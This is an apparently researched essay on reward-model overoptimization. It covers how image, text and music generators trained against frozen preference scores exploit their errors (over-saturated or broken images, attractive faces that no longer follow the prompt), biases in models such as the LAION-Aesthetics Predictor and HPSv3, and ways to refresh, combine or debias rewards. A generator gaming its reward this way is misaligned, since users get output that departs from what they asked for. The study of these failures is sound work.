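Overoptimization is training against an imperfect score past the point where real quality starts to fall, even though the score keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it for text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They could then see when the large model's score stopped rising with the smaller models' scores.

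Their simplest method was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest scorer. For this method they fitted a curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in true quality and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how well the imperfect score works at first, and β describes how quickly its errors take over. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve runs like this:

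| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gain R | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = 5, falls back to its level before training at d = 10, and is worse than that beyond it. Picking the best of about 150 answers corresponds to d = 2. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers, so with these values best-of-n sampling would never reach the peak in practice. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and moves it much further from its starting point. Its fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

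The frozen score keeps rising after quality begins to drop, so the developer needs fresh human judgments of the generator's current output to find when quality peaks. If those judges come from the exposed audience, they bring back part of the influence that freezing removed, although they only affect when training stops.

### What happens to the pictures

The same pattern appears in image generators trained against real reward models. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps against several frozen rewards while tracking other scores. The rewards included HPS, an earlier version of HPSv3, and an object detector, which checks whether the things named in the prompt appear in the picture.

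Training on HPS raised the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score but lowered measures of whether the picture contained the right things in the right places. The scores in this run began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the object detector improved object scores but lowered measures of human preference and aesthetic quality. Pictures from the HPS run became vivid, over-saturated and unrealistic, while those from the detector run became less varied and showed plain scenes built around one object.

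All the rewards had the same problem with broken structure, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such defects, and checked which one each reward model scored higher. HPS scored the picture without defects higher in 53% of pairs, which is about chance. The aesthetic score did so in 42%, and the best existing model in 68%. A generator trained on these scores therefore gets little or no penalty for an extra arm.

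The direction of the errors depends on the reward model. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine reward models using two inpainting generators, which fill in missing parts of pictures. For each gap, the generator produced 16 versions, a frozen reward model picked the best and the worst, and training pushed the generator towards the best and away from the worst. GPT-4 also rated the results for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour.

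With the generator BrushNet, training on HPSv2 gave ratings of 79, 83 and 81 on these three qualities. Training on PickScore, a reward model built from a different set of comparisons, gave 74, 75 and 71. With the second generator, FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 also gave higher ratings, but by about one point or less. The same error can help or harm depending on the generator. Training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid pictures too vivid, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones.

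Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the two reward models' training data. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's training set, the winning picture was on average 4.1 points more vivid than the losing one and 3.6 points more complex. In PickScore's training set, the differences were close to zero. This explains HPSv2's leaning well but PickScore's less well, because data that show no preference for vivid pictures should produce a neutral model, not one that steers generators towards muted ones.

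As Yuan and colleagues gave the generator more training pairs chosen by HPSv2, its scores rose on HPSv2, PickScore and two other reward models, while GPT-4's ratings fell. The four reward models presumably shared some of the same errors, so checking one frozen reward model with others could miss those errors. GPT-4's lower ratings are limited evidence, however, because it is also an AI judge.

### Combining, restraining and updating the reward

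If different reward models err in different ways, combining them should cancel some of the errors. Hong and colleagues tested this by adding the object detector to HPS. They also built a model they call ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic defects and rewards the answer "no". They tuned the wording of the question automatically on about 200 examples. It picked the sound picture in 80% of the 202 pairs. These are the results for the larger version of Janus-Pro, with another AI model, GPT-4o, as the judge:

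| Reward in training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic. Adding the detector improved all three measures over the starting generator, though Hong and colleagues still saw over-saturated colours and broken objects. ArtifactReward restored realism but lost most of the aesthetic gain. It works because someone had already identified the problem, and a defect that nobody has listed would still go unpenalised. On the smaller version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone raised all three measures, so a test on a small generator may miss the problem.

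Yuan and colleagues combined all nine of their reward models by averaging ranks. Each model ranks the 16 candidates, and the picture with the best average rank wins. This avoids adding up scores that are on unrelated scales. On one benchmark, GPT-4 gave BrushNet 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2, 82.7 after PickScore and 82.2 after the combination. For FLUX.1 Fill the figures, in the same order, were 83.9, 84.7, 84.2 and 84.6. Both times the combination scored slightly below the better single model, which makes it useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which reward model suits the generator. In a later analysis, they found that the simple combination still led to some exploitation, and proposed a version that calibrates the models against one another. Averaging also can't remove an error that all nine models share.

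The KL penalty restrains the generator without making the score more accurate. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reinforcement learning runs, it let the model score higher on the imperfect reward model at a given distance from its starting point, but with no measurable gain in true quality. They warned that this could depend on their settings. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that the penalty reduces exploitation but limits how much the generator improves. It also ties the generator to its earlier behavior, good or bad, which is a drawback for an anchor meant to hold for years.

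Mao and colleagues instead let the reward model learn during training. They collect high-quality reference pictures, and whenever the generator's pictures score higher on average than the references, they take this as a sign that the generator is exploiting the reward model. They then retrain the reward model's last layers to tell the two groups apart, so that the same trick no longer raises the score. They compared the method with Flow-GRPO, an existing reinforcement learning method for image generators, using PickScore as the reward for both. In human evaluation the new method won 70.0% of comparisons, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for image quality and its introduction gives it for aesthetics. Flow-GRPO with PickScore had produced lower-quality pictures than the generator it started from.

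The reward model in this scheme is no longer frozen, but it is anchored to reference pictures rather than to the audience. For their main experiments, Mao and colleagues made these pictures with Qwen-Image, another AI generator. A developer who did the same would be anchoring one generator to the style of a second, which presumably also learned its style from somebody's preference data. References drawn from the web would bring a different risk, because after a few years they might include the generator's own released works.

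### Whose taste the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor holds

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced a widely used frozen model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, back to the people who rated its training pictures. The predictor estimates, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much people would like a picture. LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets, released it in 2022. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures the predictor had selected, and other researchers have used the predictor's score directly as a reward.

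The ratings came from three places:

| Dataset | Pictures | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs, 2002–2012 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, about 210 ratings per picture |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures, 2022 | 294 AI enthusiasts, about 1.2 ratings per picture |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web, 2022 | 18 volunteers, about 1.5 ratings per picture |

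In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings. Most pictures in the last two datasets have a rating from just one person. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor by himself. He chose its design and the weighting of the datasets by picking the results he liked. He described its limits openly and asked others to improve on it. By January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

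Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western painting. Researchers usually treat a score of 6.5 or higher as high quality. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Pablo Picasso's median score was 5.51, and one of his 762 works reached 6.5. Édouard Cortès, a French painter of realistic street scenes, had a median of 7.09, and 208 of his 214 works reached 6.5. The predictor gives high scores to recognizable cities, landscapes and portraits. This fits its training set, where six in ten pictures were contest photographs.

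They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian or Islamic work did. Taylor and colleagues read this as a Western bias, which is likely given where the ratings came from. But the medium may explain some of the gap, since many works in those departments are objects photographed for a catalogue, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. The abstract paintings are clearer evidence because they are flat pictures like the ones that scored well.

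The predictor also lost the spread of votes that AVA, one of its sources, had recorded for each photograph, because Schuhmann trained it on the average. The AVA paper noted that photographs which divided voters tended to be unconventional. If half the voters give a picture 10 and half give it 1, its average is 5.5, so it scores lower than a picture that everybody finds mildly pleasant and rates 6. A generator trained on averages therefore learns to make mildly pleasant pictures. The AVA paper also reported lower scores in contests on themes such as fear, so the predictor may have learned to mark down certain moods as well as poor photography.

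### Dark, blurred and sorrowful pictures

HPSv3 was trained on far more data with stricter checks, but those checks narrow the range of taste it reflects. Before taking part, each annotator had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained the model only on pairs where agreement among annotators was above 95%, except for the Midjourney choices. They also added photographs, already screened by an automatic aesthetic filter, to represent the upper limit of quality. Guo and colleagues point out that discarding disagreement removes the cases where unconventional taste would show, and that nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40.

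Guo and colleagues then tested whether such models can recognize when a picture breaks the usual rules because the user asked for it. A language model rewrote 300 plain picture descriptions so that each called for two to four qualities people normally dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a lack of detail. Image generators made one picture from the original description and one from the rewritten version, and each reward model had to pick the one that better fitted the rewritten description. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

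HPSv3 was right 38% of the time, less often than chance. HPSv2.1 reached 57%, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. CLIP and BLIP, which only measure how well a picture matches a text and were not trained on human preferences, reached 91% and 97%. So the requests weren't too hard to understand, and the harm varied widely between reward models.

In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated a happy face, changed only its expression to sad, angry or afraid, and asked each model which face better matched a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 chose correctly for 19% of angry faces, 32% of fearful ones and 44% of sad ones, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. The bias toward happy faces carries over to generators trained on such scores. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly a face showed the requested emotion, the image generator Flux Dev scored 0.50 for happy faces and 0.51 for angry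 ones. A version trained partly on HPSv2.1 scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones.

They also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, strange exposure or similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a description that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored both against a description that asked for the effect, and gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of about 0 to 15. The photographs and generated pictures differ in more than these effects, but the face test doesn't have this problem and gave a result in the same direction.

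Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while polished AI pictures often get 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. BLIP matched the paintings to their descriptions almost perfectly, so the subjects were clear enough. But this is weaker evidence than it appears, because annotators compared pictures made for the same prompt, and their choices give no direct basis for comparing a Munch with an AI picture of something else. Still, a developer who uses the score as an all-purpose measure of quality, as a leaderboard does, would be ranking most paintings below most machine output.

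### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a preference for attractive faces from human raters to reward models and then to generators. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. They asked some participants to rank by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated how attractive each face was. Among the real photographs, which should be equally realistic, both groups tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. The tendency was stronger in the group ranking by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

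To see how this affects a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues converted the rankings into Elo ratings, the chess system that most such leaderboards use and that rests on the same idea as Bradley–Terry. Attractive AI faces beat less attractive real ones by 124 points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. But the attractiveness gap was 10 points out of 100 in that test, compared with 34 in the first, so the two leads aren't directly comparable.

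They then tested the reward models on 16,000 edited faces, changing one feature at a time, such as hair colour, age or nose shape. For PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any of the other 39 features (0.49 to 0.68). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. ImageReward's raters had instructions to judge match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, with less emphasis on personal taste. That fits the smaller effect of the quality wording in the human study, and suggests that developers can change which preferences they freeze by changing the question they ask raters.

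Optimizing images against a frozen reward model's score can move them away from what the user asked for. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the image generator PixArt-α produced faces with a predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjusting each picture to raise its HPSv2.1 score, predicted attractiveness was 0.87. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure how well a picture matches the prompt as well as how good it looks, but its score rose as the pictures departed from the prompt. In separate experiments, training generators on human preference models made the faces they produced younger, more female and more alike.

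A reward model that gives attractive faces high scores may be accurate if it is meant to predict which picture people would rather look at, but those scores are a mistake if it is meant to measure how good the picture is or how well it follows the request. More data doesn't resolve this, because adding raters with the same leaning only reinforces those scores.

Once a developer has named a leaning and can measure it, removing it from the score is fairly easy. Mannering and colleagues estimated each face's attractiveness with a separate model and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward:

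adjusted score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

The two constants were chosen on 1,000 pictures to make the adjusted score depend as little as possible on attractiveness while staying close to the original. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Extending the method to emotion, colour and realism would require a separate measurement of each, and someone would have to decide which leanings to remove.

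### Writing and music

Most of the evidence on frozen models of taste concerns pictures. For text, Wang and colleagues' survey lists what reward models for chat assistants tend to overrate, including length, politeness, agreement with the user and confident formatting. Those models judge answers to questions, so a reward model for fiction may not have the same errors. But one trained on quick comparisons could easily acquire some of them, and if it overrated length, a story generator trained on it would pad its prose. Expert and ordinary readers also often disagree about which of two passages is better, so the choice of annotators may matter even more for writing than for pictures.

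The music predictor in *DRAGON* learned from ratings of AI-made songs. Ma and colleagues were concerned that earlier image datasets contained no high-quality photographs, so they added some to show their model what better work looks like. A music predictor trained without outstanding human recordings has no comparable examples, and its scores for anything much better than its training songs are extrapolations. Rating songs one at a time and averaging the results also hides disagreement, as in the LAION predictor, so a style with a small, devoted following would score much like one that nobody minds.

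A developer could check a music reward model much as Mannering and colleagues checked the image models, by changing one feature of a recording at a time, such as loudness, tempo or key, and measuring how the score changes. If the model scores the same performance higher whenever it is louder, training against it would teach a generator to make loud songs, however carefully the developer chose the raters.

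## Refreshing a frozen reward model

A frozen reward model goes out of date even if no generator exploits its errors. People's tastes change after they have voted, and developers build generators whose works look or sound unlike anything in the model's training data. Both cause staleness, a gap between the model's scores and how people would rate the same works now. Developers can collect new votes and retrain the model, but by then many of the available voters have seen or heard the generator's works.

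### Works the model has never judged

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the picture people chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ma and colleagues tested older reward models on two sets of pictures. HPDv2, from 2023, covers generators only up to Stable Diffusion 2.0. HPDv3, from 2025, adds newer ones such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, along with high-quality photographs.

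| Model | Accuracy on HPDv2 | Accuracy on HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| CLIP (no training on preferences) | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% |

The older preference models lose 14 to 19 points on HPDv3, but staleness can't be the only reason, because CLIP, which wasn't trained on votes, loses 16.5. Noisy answers don't explain the drop, since annotators agreed with each other more on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. New votes alone didn't improve accuracy in this test. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP-based model on them, it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below PickScore and HPSv2, which are CLIP-based models trained on older votes. Accuracy rose to 76.9% only with a larger network.

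The ranking of 11 generators by HPSv2, an older model, still correlated with people's at 0.87, against 0.94 for HPSv3. But HPSv2 gave the same score to three strong recent generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX.1-dev. PickScore, also older, did well on weak generators but struggled with mid-ranked ones. An ageing model can apparently still recognize bad pictures after it can no longer rank good ones, and a developer training a strong generator needs that ranking.

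Some failures on new works have nothing to do with age. Mannering and colleagues show that, because preference models favour attractive faces, pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5 can outscore those from the much newer GPT-Image-2 if the older generator is asked for an attractive face and the newer one for an unattractive face.

### Tastes that move after the vote

Opinion can change quickly. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that net interest in the use of AI in making music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November, in polling by Luminate, a music and entertainment data company. A negative figure means that more people feel uncomfortable with this use of AI than comfortable with it.

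The survey recorded attitudes to AI, not taste in songs or the reasons people had changed their minds. Someone can dislike the idea of AI music and still enjoy a particular track without knowing its origin. A reward model trained on unlabelled recordings would have missed the change, though it would matter on a service that labels AI tracks, as the French streaming company Deezer does. Deezer also reports that AI songs make up about 44% of daily uploads but less than 3% of streams, and that most of those streams are fraudulent. A developer who refreshed a model from play counts would therefore be training it partly on plays by bots.

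*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 individuals over 13 weeks. They repeatedly rated 52 everyday preferences, such as food, daily routine and attitude to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, once before and once after. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. The study didn't measure tastes in art, and the count includes the ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in repeated answers. Still, a personal anchor recorded before a new job or a move could be badly wrong a few weeks later.

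Li and colleagues then built simulated users with six months of conversation each and asked 25 AI models which reply suited a user's current preferences. When a preference had changed, all 25 chose the reply that fit the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong replies. The best model got 52.8% of the questions right. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. This is a reason to ask people directly whether their tastes have changed instead of inferring it from their history.

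A developer can find out why a frozen reward model has become outdated by including old works in a new round of votes. If people now choose differently between two songs from the first survey, their tastes have changed. If they make the same choices between old songs but the model mispredicts their choices between new ones, the model needs to be trained on examples of the new works.

### New votes from exposed voters

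Suppose the developer of the song generator refreshes its reward model before round 6, and a share s of the voters has already heard two rounds of B. Those voters value A at 3 and B at 9, while the others still value A at 6 and B at 4. The refreshed model learns the averages:

A = 6(1 − s) + 3s = 6 − 3s

B = 4(1 − s) + 9s = 4 + 5s

B overtakes A when 4 + 5s exceeds 6 − 3s, which happens once s passes one quarter. Three voters in four may still prefer A at that point, but the exposed quarter prefers B more strongly. From round 6, unexposed voters value C at 9 and exposed ones at 2, so C scores 9 − 7s.

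| Share of exposed voters | A | B | C, from round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 20% | 5.40 | 5.00 | 7.60 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 5.25 | 7.25 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 6.00 | 6.20 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 6.50 | 5.50 |

With 40% exposed voters, a refresh in round 6 still correctly picks C as the best song to release, although a refresh in round 5 would have picked B. C stops winning when the share of exposed voters passes five twelfths, or about 42%. The damage from exposed voters therefore depends on the strength of the competing natural change.

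The voting method also matters, because when voters compare A with B instead of rating them, each vote counts once however strong the preference. With these values, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 88% of unexposed voters choose A and nearly all exposed voters choose B, so B wins a majority only when s exceeds 43%. Comparisons are harder to contaminate than ratings in this example, but they would be easier to contaminate if exposure turned a strong liking for A into a mild liking for B.

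The relevant share is the share of votes cast by people who have heard B, which can be much larger than their share of the audience. If a tenth of the audience has heard B and those listeners are four times as likely to vote as anyone else, they cast 31% of the votes. Fans do tend to vote more. Once B leads, the generator releases B, more voters hear it, and the next refresh starts from a higher s.

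This is lock-in again. Like Bob, who would repeat his conspiracy theories if asked, voters whose taste has shifted may simply endorse the shift, so periodic retraining may not undo it. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe an objective that resembles constant refreshing. At each time t, the system plans H steps ahead and scores all of them by the tastes people have at t:

Σ R_θₜ(s_τ, a_τ, s_τ₊₁), for τ from t to t + H − 1

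It then takes one step, looks at people's tastes again and replans. A song generator with this objective has no reason to push B, since at the start it scores every future B song at 4. It releases A for five rounds and C for the next five, and earns the full 75. But if a rival's generator or an earlier version has already taught the audience to like B, the generator scores B at 9 each time it replans, and releases it. Refreshing removes the reward for causing a shift but preserves any shift that has already happened. A taste for B might fade if people heard enough other music, but the song example assumes the shift is permanent.

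### The Arena reward model

Arena is a website where people type a request, see pictures from two unnamed generators and vote for the better one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026 and covering more than 100 generators. They removed careless voters and poor requests, then trained a large vision-language model on the rest in a single pass with the Bradley–Terry formula.

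The recent votes keep the model close to current generators, which PickScore's 2023 votes can't do. But Ban and colleagues describe no discount for older votes, so a choice from April 2025 counts as much as one from June 2026, and the model learns roughly the average taste of those 14 months. If votes arrived at an even rate, the typical one was about ten months old by 4 September 2026, the date of the leaderboard scores they report.

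The voters were heavily exposed to AI pictures, since they came to the site to look at them and every vote showed them two more. Hiding the generators' names prevents brand loyalty, but voters can still become familiar with a generator's style. The votes can't reflect pictures from the generators that Ban and colleagues trained later, so the model is an anchor for those generators, but not for their predecessors, whose pictures probably appeared in many of the comparisons.

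Ban and colleagues trained two generators using the reward model together with checks on whether pictures followed the request, then entered them on Arena. FLUX.2-dev rose by 69 points on the site's Elo scale, enough to beat its earlier version in about 60% of comparisons. Ideogram-4 rose by about 20 points. Human judgments are better evidence than most papers offer, but these come from the community whose votes supplied the reward, and nobody asked people who rarely see AI pictures. If Arena trains its next reward model on later votes, that model will learn partly from reactions to pictures the current one helped shape.

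The paper also compares the Arena model with PickScore as a training reward, which is the closest thing to a test of whether a newer snapshot helps. With the full method on FLUX.2-dev and Google's Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the Arena model beat the starting version in 66% of comparisons, and the generator trained with PickScore did so in 63%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 57% for the Arena model and 62% for PickScore. The comparison doesn't show that newer votes make a better reward, because the two models also differ in size and number of votes, and each result comes from a single training run.

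Refreshing more often means training on fewer votes. Ban and colleagues measured what that costs by training FLUX.2-dev against versions of the reward model that had seen different numbers of votes. Gemini preferred the result to the starting generator this often:

| Votes seen by the reward model | 10,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the trained generator | 53.7% | 60.7% | 61.1% | 64.2% |

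At about 12,000 votes a day, Arena collects 100,000 in little more than a week and 500,000 in six weeks. A model trained only on the last six weeks of votes might do about three points worse than one trained on all of them. This is an estimate, because the smaller versions were checkpoints from one long training run rather than models trained on the most recent votes. It suggests that a large site could refresh its model often, while a publisher with a few hundred readers willing to vote could not.

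A developer can also repair a frozen model without collecting votes. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their trained generator and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and a drift towards photographs when the request named another style. They added an automatic detector for each. When a detector fires, the picture loses any positive preference reward, but a picture without the fault gains nothing extra. With Gemini as the judge, this version beat the starting generator 63.5% of the time, while a version that gave points for avoiding the faults beat it 52.6% of the time. Exposed voters have no influence on the detectors, but the detectors can't follow a change in taste.

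### Discounting old votes

Instead of choosing between all the votes and the latest ones, a developer can give old votes less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that trains a language model straight from comparisons without a separate reward model. They let the score r depend on time, so the Bradley–Terry formula for a vote cast at time t uses the tastes of time t. To estimate tastes now, at time T, they multiply each vote's contribution to training by

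γ^(T − t − 1)

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a vote from the latest period has weight 1, a vote from 14 periods earlier about 0.49, and a vote from 45 periods earlier about 0.1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The same weights work for training a reward model.

Son and colleagues tested discounting older votes on text comparisons in which they had artificially changed the preferences. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones, to simulate a sudden change in preferences. In another, opinions on global issues moved gradually from the answers typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted current preferences correctly more than 60% of the time in the second experiment, against about 55% for methods that treat all votes alike. The gap reached about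 20 points when the change was large and recent. Adding the date to each request hardly helped. A sliding window, which drops votes past a certain age, did about as well as discounting in a small synthetic test but took longer to train. When preferences didn't change, discounting did no measurable harm.

They also prove an upper bound on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. For a fixed total amount of drift, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of votes, compared with n^(−1/2) for methods that can assume stable preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many votes instead of four times as many.

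All of this treats the latest tastes as the right ones, whatever changed them. Son and colleagues, using Carroll and colleagues' terms, describe present preferences as the most important. This is backwards for an anchor, because the latest votes usually come from the most exposed voters. Suppose the share of voters who have heard B is 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% over five rounds. An unweighted model averages these to 20% and keeps A ahead by 5.4 to 5.0. With γ at 0.5, the weighted share is 32%, and B leads by 5.6 to 5.1.

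### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting also discards old votes that are still accurate. A listener may tire of ballads and still hate distorted recordings. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets only where its predictions go wrong. The system picks one reply for each user from those written by several language models, then learns from the user's rating. It keeps a matrix recording how much evidence it has for each combination of features, and it tries uncertain options more often.

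In the usual version of this method, confidence only grows. Here, the system tracks its average error for each user, updating it after every rating as 0.3 × the old average + 0.7 × the new error. If the average was 0.1 and the system predicts 0.4 for a reply that the user rates 0.9, the new average is 0.38. Because the error of 0.5 is well above the old average, the system lowers its confidence about replies with similar features, but not about anything else, and starts trying alternatives.

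They tested it on PRISM, a collection of 1,500 people's ratings of replies from 21 language models, after altering some users' preferences. When preferences changed moderately, it beat always choosing the reply with the highest predicted rating by 4.0 points, and it beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. A model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 for picking at random. The errors that selective forgetting is meant to fix appeared for helpfulness, factual accuracy and fluency, but not for creativity, the quality closest to art.

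As an anchor, this method has the same flaw as discounting, and the flaw takes effect faster. When a listener who has come to love B rates it 9 and the system predicted 4, the surprise makes the system drop its old estimate. The method also learns from users' reactions to what it has just shown them, which makes it a form of live reward. Selective forgetting could suit an anchor if the surprising ratings came from people who hadn't heard the generator's output, but the test didn't cover that case. Neither this method nor time-weighted DPO has been tried on fiction, pictures or music.

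### Refresh dates and vintages

A developer can also fix the refresh dates in advance, say every January. This is cruder than refreshing in response to errors, but the generator can't influence the timing. If the developer instead refreshes whenever live responses drift away from the frozen scores, a generator that shifts its audience's taste also triggers the update that rewards it for doing so.

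The drawback is delay. In the song example, a refresh that puts C into production in round 6 earns 75, measured by the tastes people would have had without the generator, and each further round of delay lowers that by three points. Round 5 is too early for the developer to collect votes, because listeners still value C at 2. Meta's repeated retraining of its chat characters comes closest to a tested refresh schedule, but we can't tell from the engagement gains whether its annotators' tastes had shifted.

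Another option is to keep the old models when training new ones and compare their scores. Each model is then a vintage, a dated record of taste. Published image reward models look like a ready-made series, which *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) and Ma and colleagues describe in enough detail to compare:

| Model | Year of votes or release | Comparisons | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | About 137,000 | Expert annotators |
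| PickScore | 2023 | About 500,000 | Visitors to a public website |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | 798,000 | Annotators |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | 1.17 million | Screened annotators and Midjourney users |
| Arena | 2025–2026 | About 5 million | Arena's users |

Preference models such as PickScore and HPSv3 make a poor series over time, because the voters, instructions and networks changed along with the date. If two of them disagree about a picture, any of these changes could be the reason. A useful series would require asking the same question of people recruited in the same way each time, and training the same kind of network on their answers.

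Suppose the song developer had two such vintages, one from before the first release and one from round 6 with 30% of voters exposed:

| Vintage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Round 6, 30% exposed | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Lower of the two | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Rewarding each song by the lower of its two scores keeps the generator on A. That blocks B, whose rise comes entirely from exposure, but it also blocks C, which listeners discovered on their own. Rewarding by the newer score alone chooses C here and would choose B if the exposed share passed 42%. Comparing the two vintages shows that the scores for B and C rose, C's by more, but not why. To find out, the developer would have to record which voters had heard the generator's songs, or recruit voters who hadn't.

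## Using panels of unexposed raters

A developer can refresh a reward model without letting the generator influence the votes by recruiting voters who have never heard its songs. Unlike a frozen model, the refreshed model can follow natural changes in taste. But voters are exposed once they hear the songs they judge, so the developer must keep replacing them with unexposed people.

### How a rotating panel works

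Suppose the song developer runs a panel every January. The developer recruits several thousand members of the public and removes anyone who has heard the generator's songs, using listening logs where it has them and a questionnaire where it doesn't. Each remaining person compares a limited number of pairs of songs, perhaps 20, without seeing who made a song or how often others have played it. The developer then pays the raters, bars them from future panels and trains a reward model on their answers. That model stays frozen until the next panel.

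In the song example, a panel of unexposed raters scores B at 4 however much of it the audience has heard, unless human musicians copy the style and the panellists arrive already used to it. From round 6 the panel scores C at 9, because human musicians have by then given the panellists, like everyone else, a taste for C. A generator that follows panels held at the right times releases A for five rounds and C for five, and gets a total of 75, judged by the tastes the audience would have had without it.

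### Unexposed to what

A developer could recruit raters who are new to this generator's works, to AI-made music of any kind, or to the genre. A careless questionnaire can confuse these groups, but they produce different anchors. The table gives the total each panel leads to, judged by the tastes the audience would have had without this generator. This total depends on who made C popular.

| Panellists have never heard | Human musicians spread C | A rival's generator spread C |
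|---|---|---|
| This generator's songs | A, then C: 75 | A, then C: 75 |
| Any AI-made songs | A, then C: 75 | A throughout: 60 |
| Any songs of kind C | A throughout: 60 | A throughout: 60 |

People who have never heard C value it at 2 in every round, so a panel of them misses the change in public taste. Such a panel suits a developer who makes music for newcomers to a genre, but it is no better a guide to current taste than a survey from before the first release. Developers can end up with one by accident, because fans of a new genre probably use the same streaming services that carry the generator's songs. Removing everyone who has heard those songs then removes many of the people who know the genre.

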